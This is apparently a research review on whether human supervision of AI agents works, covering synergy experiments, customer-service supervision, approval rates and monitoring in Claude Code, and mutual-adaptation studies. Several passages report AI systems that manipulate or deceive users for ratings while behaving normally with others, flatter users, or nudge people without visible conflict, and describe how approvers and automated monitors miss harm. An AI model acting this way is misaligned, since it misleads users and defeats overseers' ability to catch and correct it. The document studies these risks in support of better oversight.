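People are unlikely to learn when to overrule an AI if nobody tells them whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether the 74 papers behind the 2024 review had given participants a chance to learn. Only ten of the papers included feedback. In a typical study, participants did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback.

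Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with synergy averaging 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out which kinds of explanation go with wrong answers. This could also be why the 2024 review found that explanations made no overall difference.

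The evidence is only suggestive. The 0.30 estimate comes from just 24 effect sizes, and none of the original experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, although the direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics one at a time.

It would be harder to give feedback to someone supervising an agent. A programmer who wrongly approves a deletion may not find out for weeks, and a misaligned agent would have a reason to hide the damage. When harm is rare, even accurate feedback mostly confirms that approving was fine. Someone who has approved 500 harmless requests knows the agent's usual behaviour well but has learned very little about what a harmful request looks like.

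### Working with agents

Most of the experiments in the 2024 review used AI that only gave advice. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), people shared a workspace with an agent that could search, write and run code. Over 150 sessions, 99 people worked with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan trips, analyse data or summarise earlier research. They preferred the joint result to that of a fully autonomous agent in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for research summaries.

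The autonomous agent received only the user's first request, while the collaborative agent could ask which cities the user wanted to see. The user therefore improved the result partly by explaining what they wanted. This helps with one source of unwanted behaviour, an agent's lack of information about what its user wants, but the study didn't test whether the user would notice a harmful action. It also had no condition in which people worked alone.

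In a separate test, a language model played the user and each team had at most 30 steps. Teams that finished generally produced better results than autonomous agents, but teams often had a lower completion rate. With GPT-4o, teams completed 74% of travel plans, compared with 87% for the autonomous agent, but the average quality of completed plans was higher, at 0.67 rather than 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an unfinished plan counts as zero, the autonomous agent scores 0.52 and the collaborative one 0.49. On the same measure, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher when collaborating (0.64) than when working autonomously (0.57). Agents in the failed sessions often ignored messages or repeated themselves, and newer models may do this less.

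*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports 1,482 sessions with simulated people in the same environment. Adding collaborators could lower performance when nothing coordinated them. Teams performed better when they had a shared memory and a designated member had to approve certain actions, and the improvement was clearest in teams of three. Approval may therefore help partly by making clear who is responsible for what. But simulated approvers may not get tired or bored as people do, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last.

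Some of the strongest results for collaboration come from tasks that researchers chose because AI fails at them. In *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), 45 experienced programmers solved coding problems with and without an agent. The agent alone passed 0.67% of the tests, the programmers alone 18.89% and the two together 31.11%. But the researchers accepted a type of problem only if their baseline model solved at most 5% of the examples and several leading models at most 10% each. They also made the problems tedious to solve by hand. The gain over programmers alone is informative, but the agent scored near zero because of how the problems were chosen. A stronger agent might solve many of them alone.

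The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) also concludes from a data-science competition that people and AI together can outperform either alone. In the best entries, people chose the strategy and agents did the routine work. These competitors may also have been more skilled than the others, so this division of work may not fully explain their results.

In the largest experiment on teamwork, *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's report. People paired with an agent each made 50% more advertisements than people paired with another person, but two people together still made about a third more in total than one person with an agent. Raters scored the agent teams' text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images about 0.1 points lower.

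Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in clicks, cost per click or how long readers spent on the report. The experiment had no condition in which a person or an agent worked alone, so it measures neither augmentation nor synergy.

The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit an advertisement, so a person had to make every submission. People with an agent made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. It is unknown whether they also checked the agent's text less carefully. Before the field test, the researchers removed eight advertisements that might have broken the platform's rules, such as those on violence or drugs. This was sensible, but a study of oversight would also need to examine which teams had submitted these advertisements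 and why.

### Taking over from an agent at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how customer-service workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba supervised an AI agent. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent on standard enquiries while they handled other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent. The agent wrote to customers without waiting for approval, so the supervisors were "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Software monitored the agent's chats for problems and transferred chats to the supervisors, who could also step in unprompted.

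For standard enquiries, chats became 16.8% shorter in the group with the agent, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers were about equally likely to return with the same problem. The researchers then matched chats that the agent had started with similar ones that people had handled throughout.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers returning | Rating |
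|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Supervisors could make up for the agent's technical limits, but they were much less successful once a customer was upset. In those chats they replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues think the handover came too late, when the supervisors saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the handover, and conversations that upset customers may have been harder from the start. Workers were also paid for standard enquiries by the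 number of chats, not their quality, so they had little reason to put extra effort into a difficult one.

Supervisors started about 19% of the takeovers themselves and an automated monitor started the rest, so they relied heavily on the monitor to know when to look. Their other chats got slightly better ratings, apparently because the agent had freed some of their attention.

Because Alibaba didn't run the agent without supervisors, the experiment shows what happened when a supervised agent replaced a person, but not how much difference the supervision made. It measured speed, ratings and repeat contacts, which wouldn't necessarily reveal whether the agent had promised a refund it shouldn't have or disclosed a customer's data.

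### How accuracy can fall while safety improves

Human review can make a system much safer even if it lowers accuracy on ordinary work. Suppose an agent working alone makes ordinary errors in 100 of every 1,000 tasks, each with a loss of 1, and takes a disastrous action in one task, with a loss of 1,000. The total loss is 1,100. If a person must approve the agent's work, ordinary errors rise to 120, including good work the person wrongly refuses, but the person stops half of the disasters. The expected loss per 1,000 tasks falls to 120 + 500 = 620, although accuracy on ordinary work drops from 90% to 88%.

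An experimenter who measured only accuracy would report that the person made things worse. But, as in the off-switch games, the rare harm is so severe that stopping just 2% of the disasters would make up for the extra errors. The 2024 review notes that people may be worth keeping where they reduce rare and very harmful errors, even if AI is more accurate on average.

That possibility is not evidence that people do prevent such errors. People can also cause them, for instance by overruling an agent that was right. The reviews can't settle the question because experiments of the usual size include too few disasters. If 100 people each do 30 tasks and one task in 1,000 goes disastrously wrong, the experiment will include about three disasters.

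A correct result doesn't show that someone supervised well, because a person who checks the wrong thing will still approve correct work whenever the agent happens to be right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose code sometimes contained defects that produced no visible error. Participants ran tests and inspected the output but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They found far more defects in some tasks than in others but were about equally confident in every task.

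### What a decisive experiment would measure

To find out whether having a person in the loop prevents serious harm, researchers would have to compare the same agent, with the same tools, with and without that person. Because many companies would use an automated check instead of a person, the experiment should randomly assign sessions to four conditions: no check, a person, an automated check, or both. This would show how much a person adds to an automated check, which matters more in practice than how much a person adds when there is no other check.

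The agent would also have to misbehave in the way people worry about. In some sessions it could make honest mistakes, and in others it could pursue a harmful side goal and try to win approval for it. Participants should do work that matters to them, in a copy of their own systems where nothing can do lasting damage. Researchers would have to plant most of the harmful actions, since waiting for natural ones would take too long. Estimating the share of harmful actions that people catch to within 5 percentage points would take up to about 400 planted actions, if each goes to a different person. Planting several per person would require fewer participants but might make them unusually suspicious.

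Counting the stopped actions isn't enough, because some of them may have been harmless. The bail trial had the same difficulty, known as the selective labels problem, because nobody could observe how a person held on cash bail would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare decisions made with and without the risk assessment, because it was randomly assigned to cases. In a test environment, researchers can do better by letting a copy of each blocked action run and recording the result. They should also set the loss for each kind of outcome beforehand, including delays and good work refused, so that nobody can choose the weights after seeing the results.

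For systems already in use, Khosravi and Huo propose having the person alone or the agent alone repeat a random sample of tasks. Their method repeats a task more often when its result is hard to predict and when the comparison is close, and less often when repeating it is expensive. In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, the method correctly found 77% of the time that the partnership beat both alternatives, compared with 65% for a standard method. It did worse than the standard method when the two comparisons were equally hard. This approach would measure average performance well, but a random sample would contain few disasters.

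In the off-switch games, the value of a veto depended on how often the agent proposed something harmful, as well as on the catch rate. Planted actions can't show how often agents do serious harm unprompted, so that has to be measured in real use.

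## Experiments on mutual adaptation between people and AI

Most experiments on joint performance tested a person and a system once, which gave neither much chance to change. Co-adaptation happens over time, and experiments differ in how much of it they capture. In one-way influence, one side changes the other but stays the same. In two-way adaptation, both sides adjust to each other while they work. In a closed loop, the developer also retrains the system on behaviour that the system has already altered. The concern about tired people's approvals becoming training data is about a closed loop.

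Few studies measure change on both sides. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and recorded who adapted to whom. In 23, neither side adapted; in 12, the person adapted to the AI; in 8, the AI adapted to the person; and in 7, both adapted. Only 11 of the 50 observed more than one episode of interaction. These shares are not estimates for the whole field, because the review was meant to cover the range of methods rather than every study, and it includes some theory. They probably overstate how common mutual adaptation is, because the search was for adaptive collaboration.

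### A small bias that grew inside a network

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced how a small human bias passed into an AI system and from there to other people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in all. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second at a time, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias that was slight and statistically significant.

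The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups, again evenly balanced. It classified 65.3% of them as more sad, so its bias was about five times as large as the participants'.

The amplification came from noise in the answers. Suppose the training answers were random, with a 53% chance of "sad". A network that also answered "sad" at random 53% of the time would match 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of them, while one that always answered "sad" would match 53%. Training favours the better match, so a bias of 3 points above an even split grows to 50. Glickman and Sharot found this pattern when they trained the network on answers with about the same bias but different amounts of noise.

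| Answers used for training | Share correct | Bias in the answers | Bias of the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True averages with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' judgements | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The network trained on participants' judgements was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the participants themselves. Someone choosing between the two would have had a reason to trust the network, even though most of its mistakes were in the same direction.

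Fifty new participants then worked with this network. When they judged faces without it, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 groups of faces, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched 33% of the time.

Their first answers are more revealing because participants gave them before seeing the network's answers for the same faces. The share of "more sad" first answers averaged 56.3%, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last as participants learned the network's bias and applied it themselves.

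People did not pass the bias on to each other in this way. Glickman and Sharot had a group of people study the original participants' answers and then judge new faces. This group answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the original 53.1%. Another 50 participants then worked with this group's answers instead of the network's. They answered "more sad" 51.5% of the time on average, not significantly different from the 50.6% when they worked alone.

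The network's answers were more biased than the human ones, but participants also knew the answers came from an AI. To separate the two effects, the researchers told two more groups of 50 the wrong source for the answers they saw.

| Who produced the answers | What participants were told | Switched after a disagreement | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | An AI | 33% | 61.4% |
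| Network | A person | 17% | 55.3% |
| People | An AI | 32% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | 11% | No increase over time |

Participants who thought they were working with an AI switched to their partner's answer about a third of the time, regardless of who had produced it. Both the label and the actual source of the answers contributed to the slower drift in participants' own judgement. Hiding that the answers came from an AI roughly halved how often participants switched, but they still picked up some of its bias. Beliefs about a partner also mattered in the cooperative word game in *Human Alignment* (Tanguy, Janssens and colleagues, 2025). People used language differently with a language model than with another person, and the difference depended partly on which they believed they were playing with.

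### Accurate partners and unnoticed influence

The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three simple programs in turn. One was always correct, one guessed about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one made errors as large as the biased program's but in both directions.

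With the correct program, the average error in participants' own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. The program with random errors produced no significant bias. In follow-up experiments where 50 people used a single program for longer, the correct program reduced errors by 3.6 points, while people using the biased program overestimated by about 5 points.

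Participants said the correct program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. Supervisors are therefore unlikely to report reliably whether an agent has swayed their judgement.

A further experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for pictures of financial managers. Participants chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% of the time after seeing them for 1.5 seconds each. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

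Despite the paper's title, these experiments did not test a full feedback loop, because the researchers trained the network once and never retrained it on the answers of people it had influenced. By the last block, those answers had a bias of 11.4 points, nearly four times the 3.1-point bias in the network's training data. Retraining on them might well have made the network even more biased, much as old evidence keeps growing above the threshold in Qiu and colleagues' lock-in theorem.

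But practice could also have held the bias back, because participants who judged faces alone were most biased at the start and lost most or all of the bias as they practiced. The experiments also don't show whether people keep a bias after they stop working with the system they learned it from.

### Learning a partner's habits

Many experiments on cooperation between people and AI use Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research, in which two players deliver as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and put it in a dish.

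Sixty people each played with one of three kinds of agent in five kitchens. Two kinds had trained only with other AI agents, while the third had trained with a crude imitation of human players, built from roughly 16 recorded games per kitchen. Overall, the third kind scored significantly higher with real people than either of the others.

Agents that train only with each other can develop habits that nobody else understands. In the card game Hanabi, agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents relied on everybody moving around in one direction and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way.

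None of these agents learned during play, so the person had to do all the adapting. People learned which path the agent kept trying to take and stayed off it. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the rigid agents did less badly with real people than with a simulated person who couldn't learn. A team may therefore improve because the person has learned to work around the agent.

People can also adapt in ways that a team's score doesn't show. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes a later Overcooked study in which people working with an AI partner gradually took over more of the deliveries, but the team's performance did not change.

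*CooT* (2025) describes an agent that adjusts its play using the record of earlier rounds with a partner. Thirty-six people played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents, and 18 of them liked this one best, compared with about nine expected by chance. Participants often remarked that its coordination improved as they played.

If an agent assumes that a person's habits are fixed and adapts to them while the person is also adapting to the agent, the two may never settle into a stable way of working together. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by training in stages. They trained simulated partners to adapt to agents with fixed habits, then froze those partners and trained the final agent to work with them. Because the agent and its partners never learned at the same time, they had no chance to develop conventions that only they understood.

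In the test, an agent and a person had to agree on one of three salads without talking, then make it together. With 25 people, the staged training produced more successful teams than earlier methods, and people found the agent more responsive. The method assumes that people adapt by reasoning about their partner, but Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always do this. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) provides other evidence that both sides can settle, from three experiments on people and machines that adapted to each other.

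Most of these experiments last minutes rather than months. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), each person played one four-minute game with each of three agents. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played one short round with each of six agents, and the typical session took 34 minutes. The person and the agent also share a score, so the agent has nothing to gain by misleading the person. These games show that people and agents can learn to work smoothly together, but they don't show whether a person who is used to an agent still notices when it does something wrong.

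### A robot that tested how far people would follow

Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues had already studied adaptation with physical robots, and *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) summarises that work. In one method, called cross-training, a person and a robot practised a task in a virtual workspace and then swapped roles, which let the robot learn what the person wanted from it. The teams worked together more fluently afterwards, and people trusted the robot more.

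*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) tested a robot that both adapted to the person and tried to change the person's mind. Fifty-one people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles. Each person first chose which bottle the robot should pick up, and the experimenters then programmed the robot to value the other bottle slightly more, at 11 points instead of 10.

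For one group, the robot always went to the bottle it scored higher. For another, it always helped with the person's choice. For a third, it first moved straight ahead, towards neither bottle, and watched whether the person followed or kept pushing towards their own choice. If the person seemed willing to switch, it then headed for the higher-scoring bottle. Each step of open disagreement took up to 0.32 points off the robot's score, so just over three steps at the full penalty would outweigh the one point it could gain. The robot therefore went along with people who seemed likely to keep insisting on their choice.

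Of the 16 people who worked with this third robot, 12 switched to its bottle in at least one of three attempts, and 9 did so in the last. Only 2 of 17 changed their choice when the robot followed them. People trusted the robot that tested them more than the one that ignored them. Their trust in it did not differ significantly from their trust in the one that followed them, though a difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

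Nikolaidis and colleagues describe such a robot as guiding people towards a better way of doing the task. In their experiment, the bottle the robot favoured was better only because the experimenters had programmed the robot to score it higher, and most people gave up their own choice anyway. The description would be fair if the robot had detected, say, that one bottle was heavier and should go in the bin first. A robot with a wrong goal could use the same method. It would resist a little at first, find out who gives way, and back down with everyone else before they stopped trusting it, so someone checking for open conflict between people and the robot would find very little.

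### When a better system makes the team worse

People adapt to a system partly by learning where it goes wrong, and an update can make that knowledge useless. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that an AI's predictions are reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces the AI with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts its predictions for them.

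In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and the worker could accept it or have the object checked. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and checking earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting earned an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. A worker who learned which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares, and checked only those could earn an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

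Suppose a new version is right 85% of the time, but all its mistakes are on objects that the worker has learned to accept. Until the worker notices, the team loses nearly all its earnings even though the AI has improved, because each object is worth only 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents.

In one experiment, workers went through 150 objects with help from an AI called Marvin. Halfway through, some workers got a new version that was 85% accurate instead of 80%. Those whose new version made new kinds of mistakes did worse than workers who kept the old version, because they had to relearn when to trust it. Workers did better when the new version made only kinds of mistakes they already knew.

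Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this kind of compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions were more accurate overall, but they correctly predicted only 40% to 76% of the cases that the earlier versions had got right.

The proposed remedy is to penalise new mistakes during training, by minimising

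*L* + *λD*.

Here *L* is the ordinary measure of error, *D* measures error only on the examples that the old version got right, and *λ* sets how much those errors count. In tests, this made updates somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, though high compatibility could require a larger loss.

The experiment predates current agents, and its task was artificial. The problem may be worse for someone approving an agent's actions, because that person seldom gets the immediate feedback that Marvin's users had. An update that makes the agent safer on average could still shift its remaining harmful actions to cases that the person has stopped checking.

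### Mutual adaptation with simulated people

Some researchers want people and AI to adapt to each other by design. In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) argue that the usual approach treats human thinking as fixed and makes the AI conform to it. In their main test, an AI must cross a grid with obstacles. It sees only the squares around it, while a partner sees the whole map and sends it short messages. Teams reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts when both sides adapted and in 70.3% when only the AI did.

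The "human" partner in Li and Song's experiment was a program that garbled some of its messages to imitate human error and occasionally revised what its messages meant. They list this as a limitation, although they present the result in their abstract as a finding about humans and AI. They showed that two programs do better when both can learn than when one stays fixed. This is weak evidence about people, because agents that had trained together successfully in Hanabi and Overcooked then confused their human partners.

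The system in which only the AI adapted also lacked a learned message code, a component for matching the two sides' internal representations, and an automated instructor, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point gain came from the partner's adaptation. Li and Song also tested 15 variants of their own system, with changes such as a larger network or a looser limit on how far each side could adapt. Supposedly under the same conditions as the main experiment, these variants reached the goal in only 3% to 16% of attempts. The paper does not explain why such changes would reduce success so much, which makes the 85.5% success rate hard to rely on.

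Mutual adaptation also improved safety by a reported 23%, with safety defined as reaching the goal and avoiding collisions in unfamiliar conditions. Neither program had a harmful goal that the other might have failed to notice.

*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should deliberately influence how people see it. The agent would estimate a person's trust, expectations and satisfaction, and would be scored on both the person's satisfaction and the task. If its estimate of trust fell, it might slow down or explain its movements, even though the work would take longer.

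This work proposes such an agent but does not test one. In a preliminary study, students were told to drive a robot either competently or incompetently, and observers who didn't know the instructions could largely tell which (the correlation was 0.69). This supports the modest assumption that a robot's behaviour affects what people think of it, but the robot did not adapt to anyone.

Tsoi and colleagues recognise the main danger, which they call influential inseparability. An agent that can improve someone's state of mind can use the same ability to worsen it. They argue that agents influence people whether or not designers intend it, so modelling the influence openly is safer than ignoring it. This is reasonable up to a point, but an agent that scores higher when people are satisfied also has an incentive to influence them.

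The agent's behavior depends heavily on what counts as satisfaction. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that the score might reward high trust or accurate expectations, among other things, and these goals can conflict. After a serious mistake, an agent rewarded for accurate expectations should let the person's trust fall, while one rewarded for high trust would do better to persuade the person to keep trusting it.

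### Training on what users like

In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Some of the models learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. They could also identify the users on whom this worked and behave normally with everyone else. A developer who tested such a model only on those other users would probably find nothing wrong with it.

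Those users were simulated, so the experiment shows what training can do to a model but not how often real people would reward manipulation. Trials of agreeable chatbots have since addressed how real people respond, including one that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*.

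On average, 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, including actions that involved deception or broke the law. If people endorsed 40 of 100 actions, the models would endorse about 60. Agreeable answers made users less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict with another person or to repair the relationship, but users preferred those answers and trusted them more.

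Training on these preferences would therefore favour the answers that made people's judgement worse. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers already have an incentive to favour such answers, because people tend to prefer systems that feel agreeable.

Hopkins and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which flattery keeps people coming back to the chatbot. This can happen even if the chatbot never changes. The loop is closed in the stricter sense only if the developer trains the next version on those people's reactions. The *Science* trials measured how people responded to agreeable answers but did not retrain a model on those responses.

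Some evidence comes from longer use, though it is harder to interpret. Hopkins and colleagues describe a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally, whether they used text or voice. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round.

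Chatbot users asking about their own behaviour have a personal reason to want agreement, whereas a programmer approving an agent's commands may not care whether the agent is right about an old branch. The closest parallel in programming is when the bad idea is the programmer's own. An agreeable agent would probably go along with it, and then neither would be checking the other.

To observe the whole loop, researchers would have to train a model on people's reactions, give it back to the same people, and repeat, while a comparison group kept the original model. They would also need to test each person's judgement without the AI at every stage, because approval rates alone would be ambiguous.

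## What records of deployed systems show

Few experiments follow anyone beyond a single session. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and records of that use can capture habits that take months to form. But unlike in an experiment, nobody has marked which of the approved actions were harmful, and people choose how closely to supervise, so users who supervise differently may also be doing different work.

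### What users of Claude Code approve

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with the 93% it had reported in March. The company thinks such a high rate suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, although it grants that most of the requests are probably safe.

The refusal rate alone can't show how carefully people read requests. Very different situations could lead a user to refuse 30 requests out of 1,000.

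| | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible agent, perfect reviewer | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliable agent, reviewer who refuses at random | 1 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| Unreliable agent, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |

The last row is surely too gloomy for routine coding, but the approval rate alone doesn't rule it out.

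Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for single requests. This suggests that people read plans more closely than commands, which is Anthropic's interpretation. But some of the gap would probably exist even if people read both with equal care. A plan comes before the work starts, so a user may reject it just because they would rather do the job another way. Once the user has corrected the plan, the commands that carry it out should need fewer refusals.

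The 97% also excludes actions that users have told the software not to ask about. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some of these commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% of these rules as allowing any command and another 43% as allowing any script in a language such as Python, which it considers practically the same thing.

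The approval rate rose between the two reports. If people had mostly silenced routine requests, it should have fallen, because the remaining requests would be more questionable. The rise could mean people were reading less, but the agent was also improving, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it measured the rate the same way both times.

Approving one risky command without reading it may also make the automated check more likely to allow the next. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and auto mode missed nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, auto mode had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier.

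### Manual and automatic approval in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live service's database.

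Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity which the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity the company tested.

The records don't establish that switching to auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half, because users chose their own mode and may prefer to approve actions by hand when the work is dangerous. Anthropic recommends this for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions may contain more serious accidents even if people are the better safeguard.

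Because the analysis starts from flagged sessions, its result also depends on how often each kind of session is flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, they would flag 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions, of which about six and seven, respectively, would involve serious harm. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall. The order reverses whenever auto mode sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. They might well be flagged more often, since auto mode lets the agent work for longer without stopping, but Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates. If manual sessions are flagged more often, the true gap is wider than the published one.

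Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the model graded or how often people agreed with its grades. The grades also depend on whether the model counted clicking "approve" as asking for an action. If it did, it would have left some harm in the manual sessions uncounted, and 6.3% would be too low.

In manual mode, a harmful command may also have run without a person seeing it, because a broad rule such as "allow any Python script" lets commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets such rules aside and checks the commands. Part of the difference between the modes may therefore come from whether commands were checked at all, rather than whether a person or a machine checked them. The comparison still shows that serious, unrequested harm occurs in real sessions even when users choose manual approval.

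### How supervision changes with experience

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

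Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step (human in the loop) to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong (human on the loop). That may be right, but interruptions could also rise without users becoming more vigilant. New users can refuse a command at the approval prompt, while experienced users who have turned prompts off can only interrupt, so the same number of objections would produce more interruptions.

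It is also unclear how much individual users change. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the 40% figure applies at about 750 sessions, as The Decoder reported. To reach that number by February 2026, a user would need around five sessions a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start, while more cautious people may have used it less or given up.

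Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so users typically don't leave the agent alone for long. But someone who starts a 45-minute turn is unlikely to watch all of it, and Bainbridge's point about the limits of vigilance would apply to anyone who tried.

Anthropic also looked at 998,481 actions that agents took through its programming interface, which other companies use to build products. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some form, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, which are the hardest to check. Claude classified each action separately and couldn't distinguish real financial trades from simulated ones or determine whether the person in the loop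 was paying attention.

### What developers say they check

Usage logs record what people clicked but not whether they read the request first. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in 25 countries about how they supervise coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The survey covered seven types of action, such as running destructive commands, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets, such as passwords, and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for connecting to the internet or outside tools (36%).

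Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily look as closely at its actions. About half of the developers sampled said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate real difference. Reviewing actions matters because reading the finished code won't reveal that the agent copied a password or deleted a file while writing it. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

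Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

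Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give their agents more freedom make up for it with other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can reach. More autonomy was associated with less careful approval in 48 of the 77 combinations they tested, and with more safeguards in none of 110.

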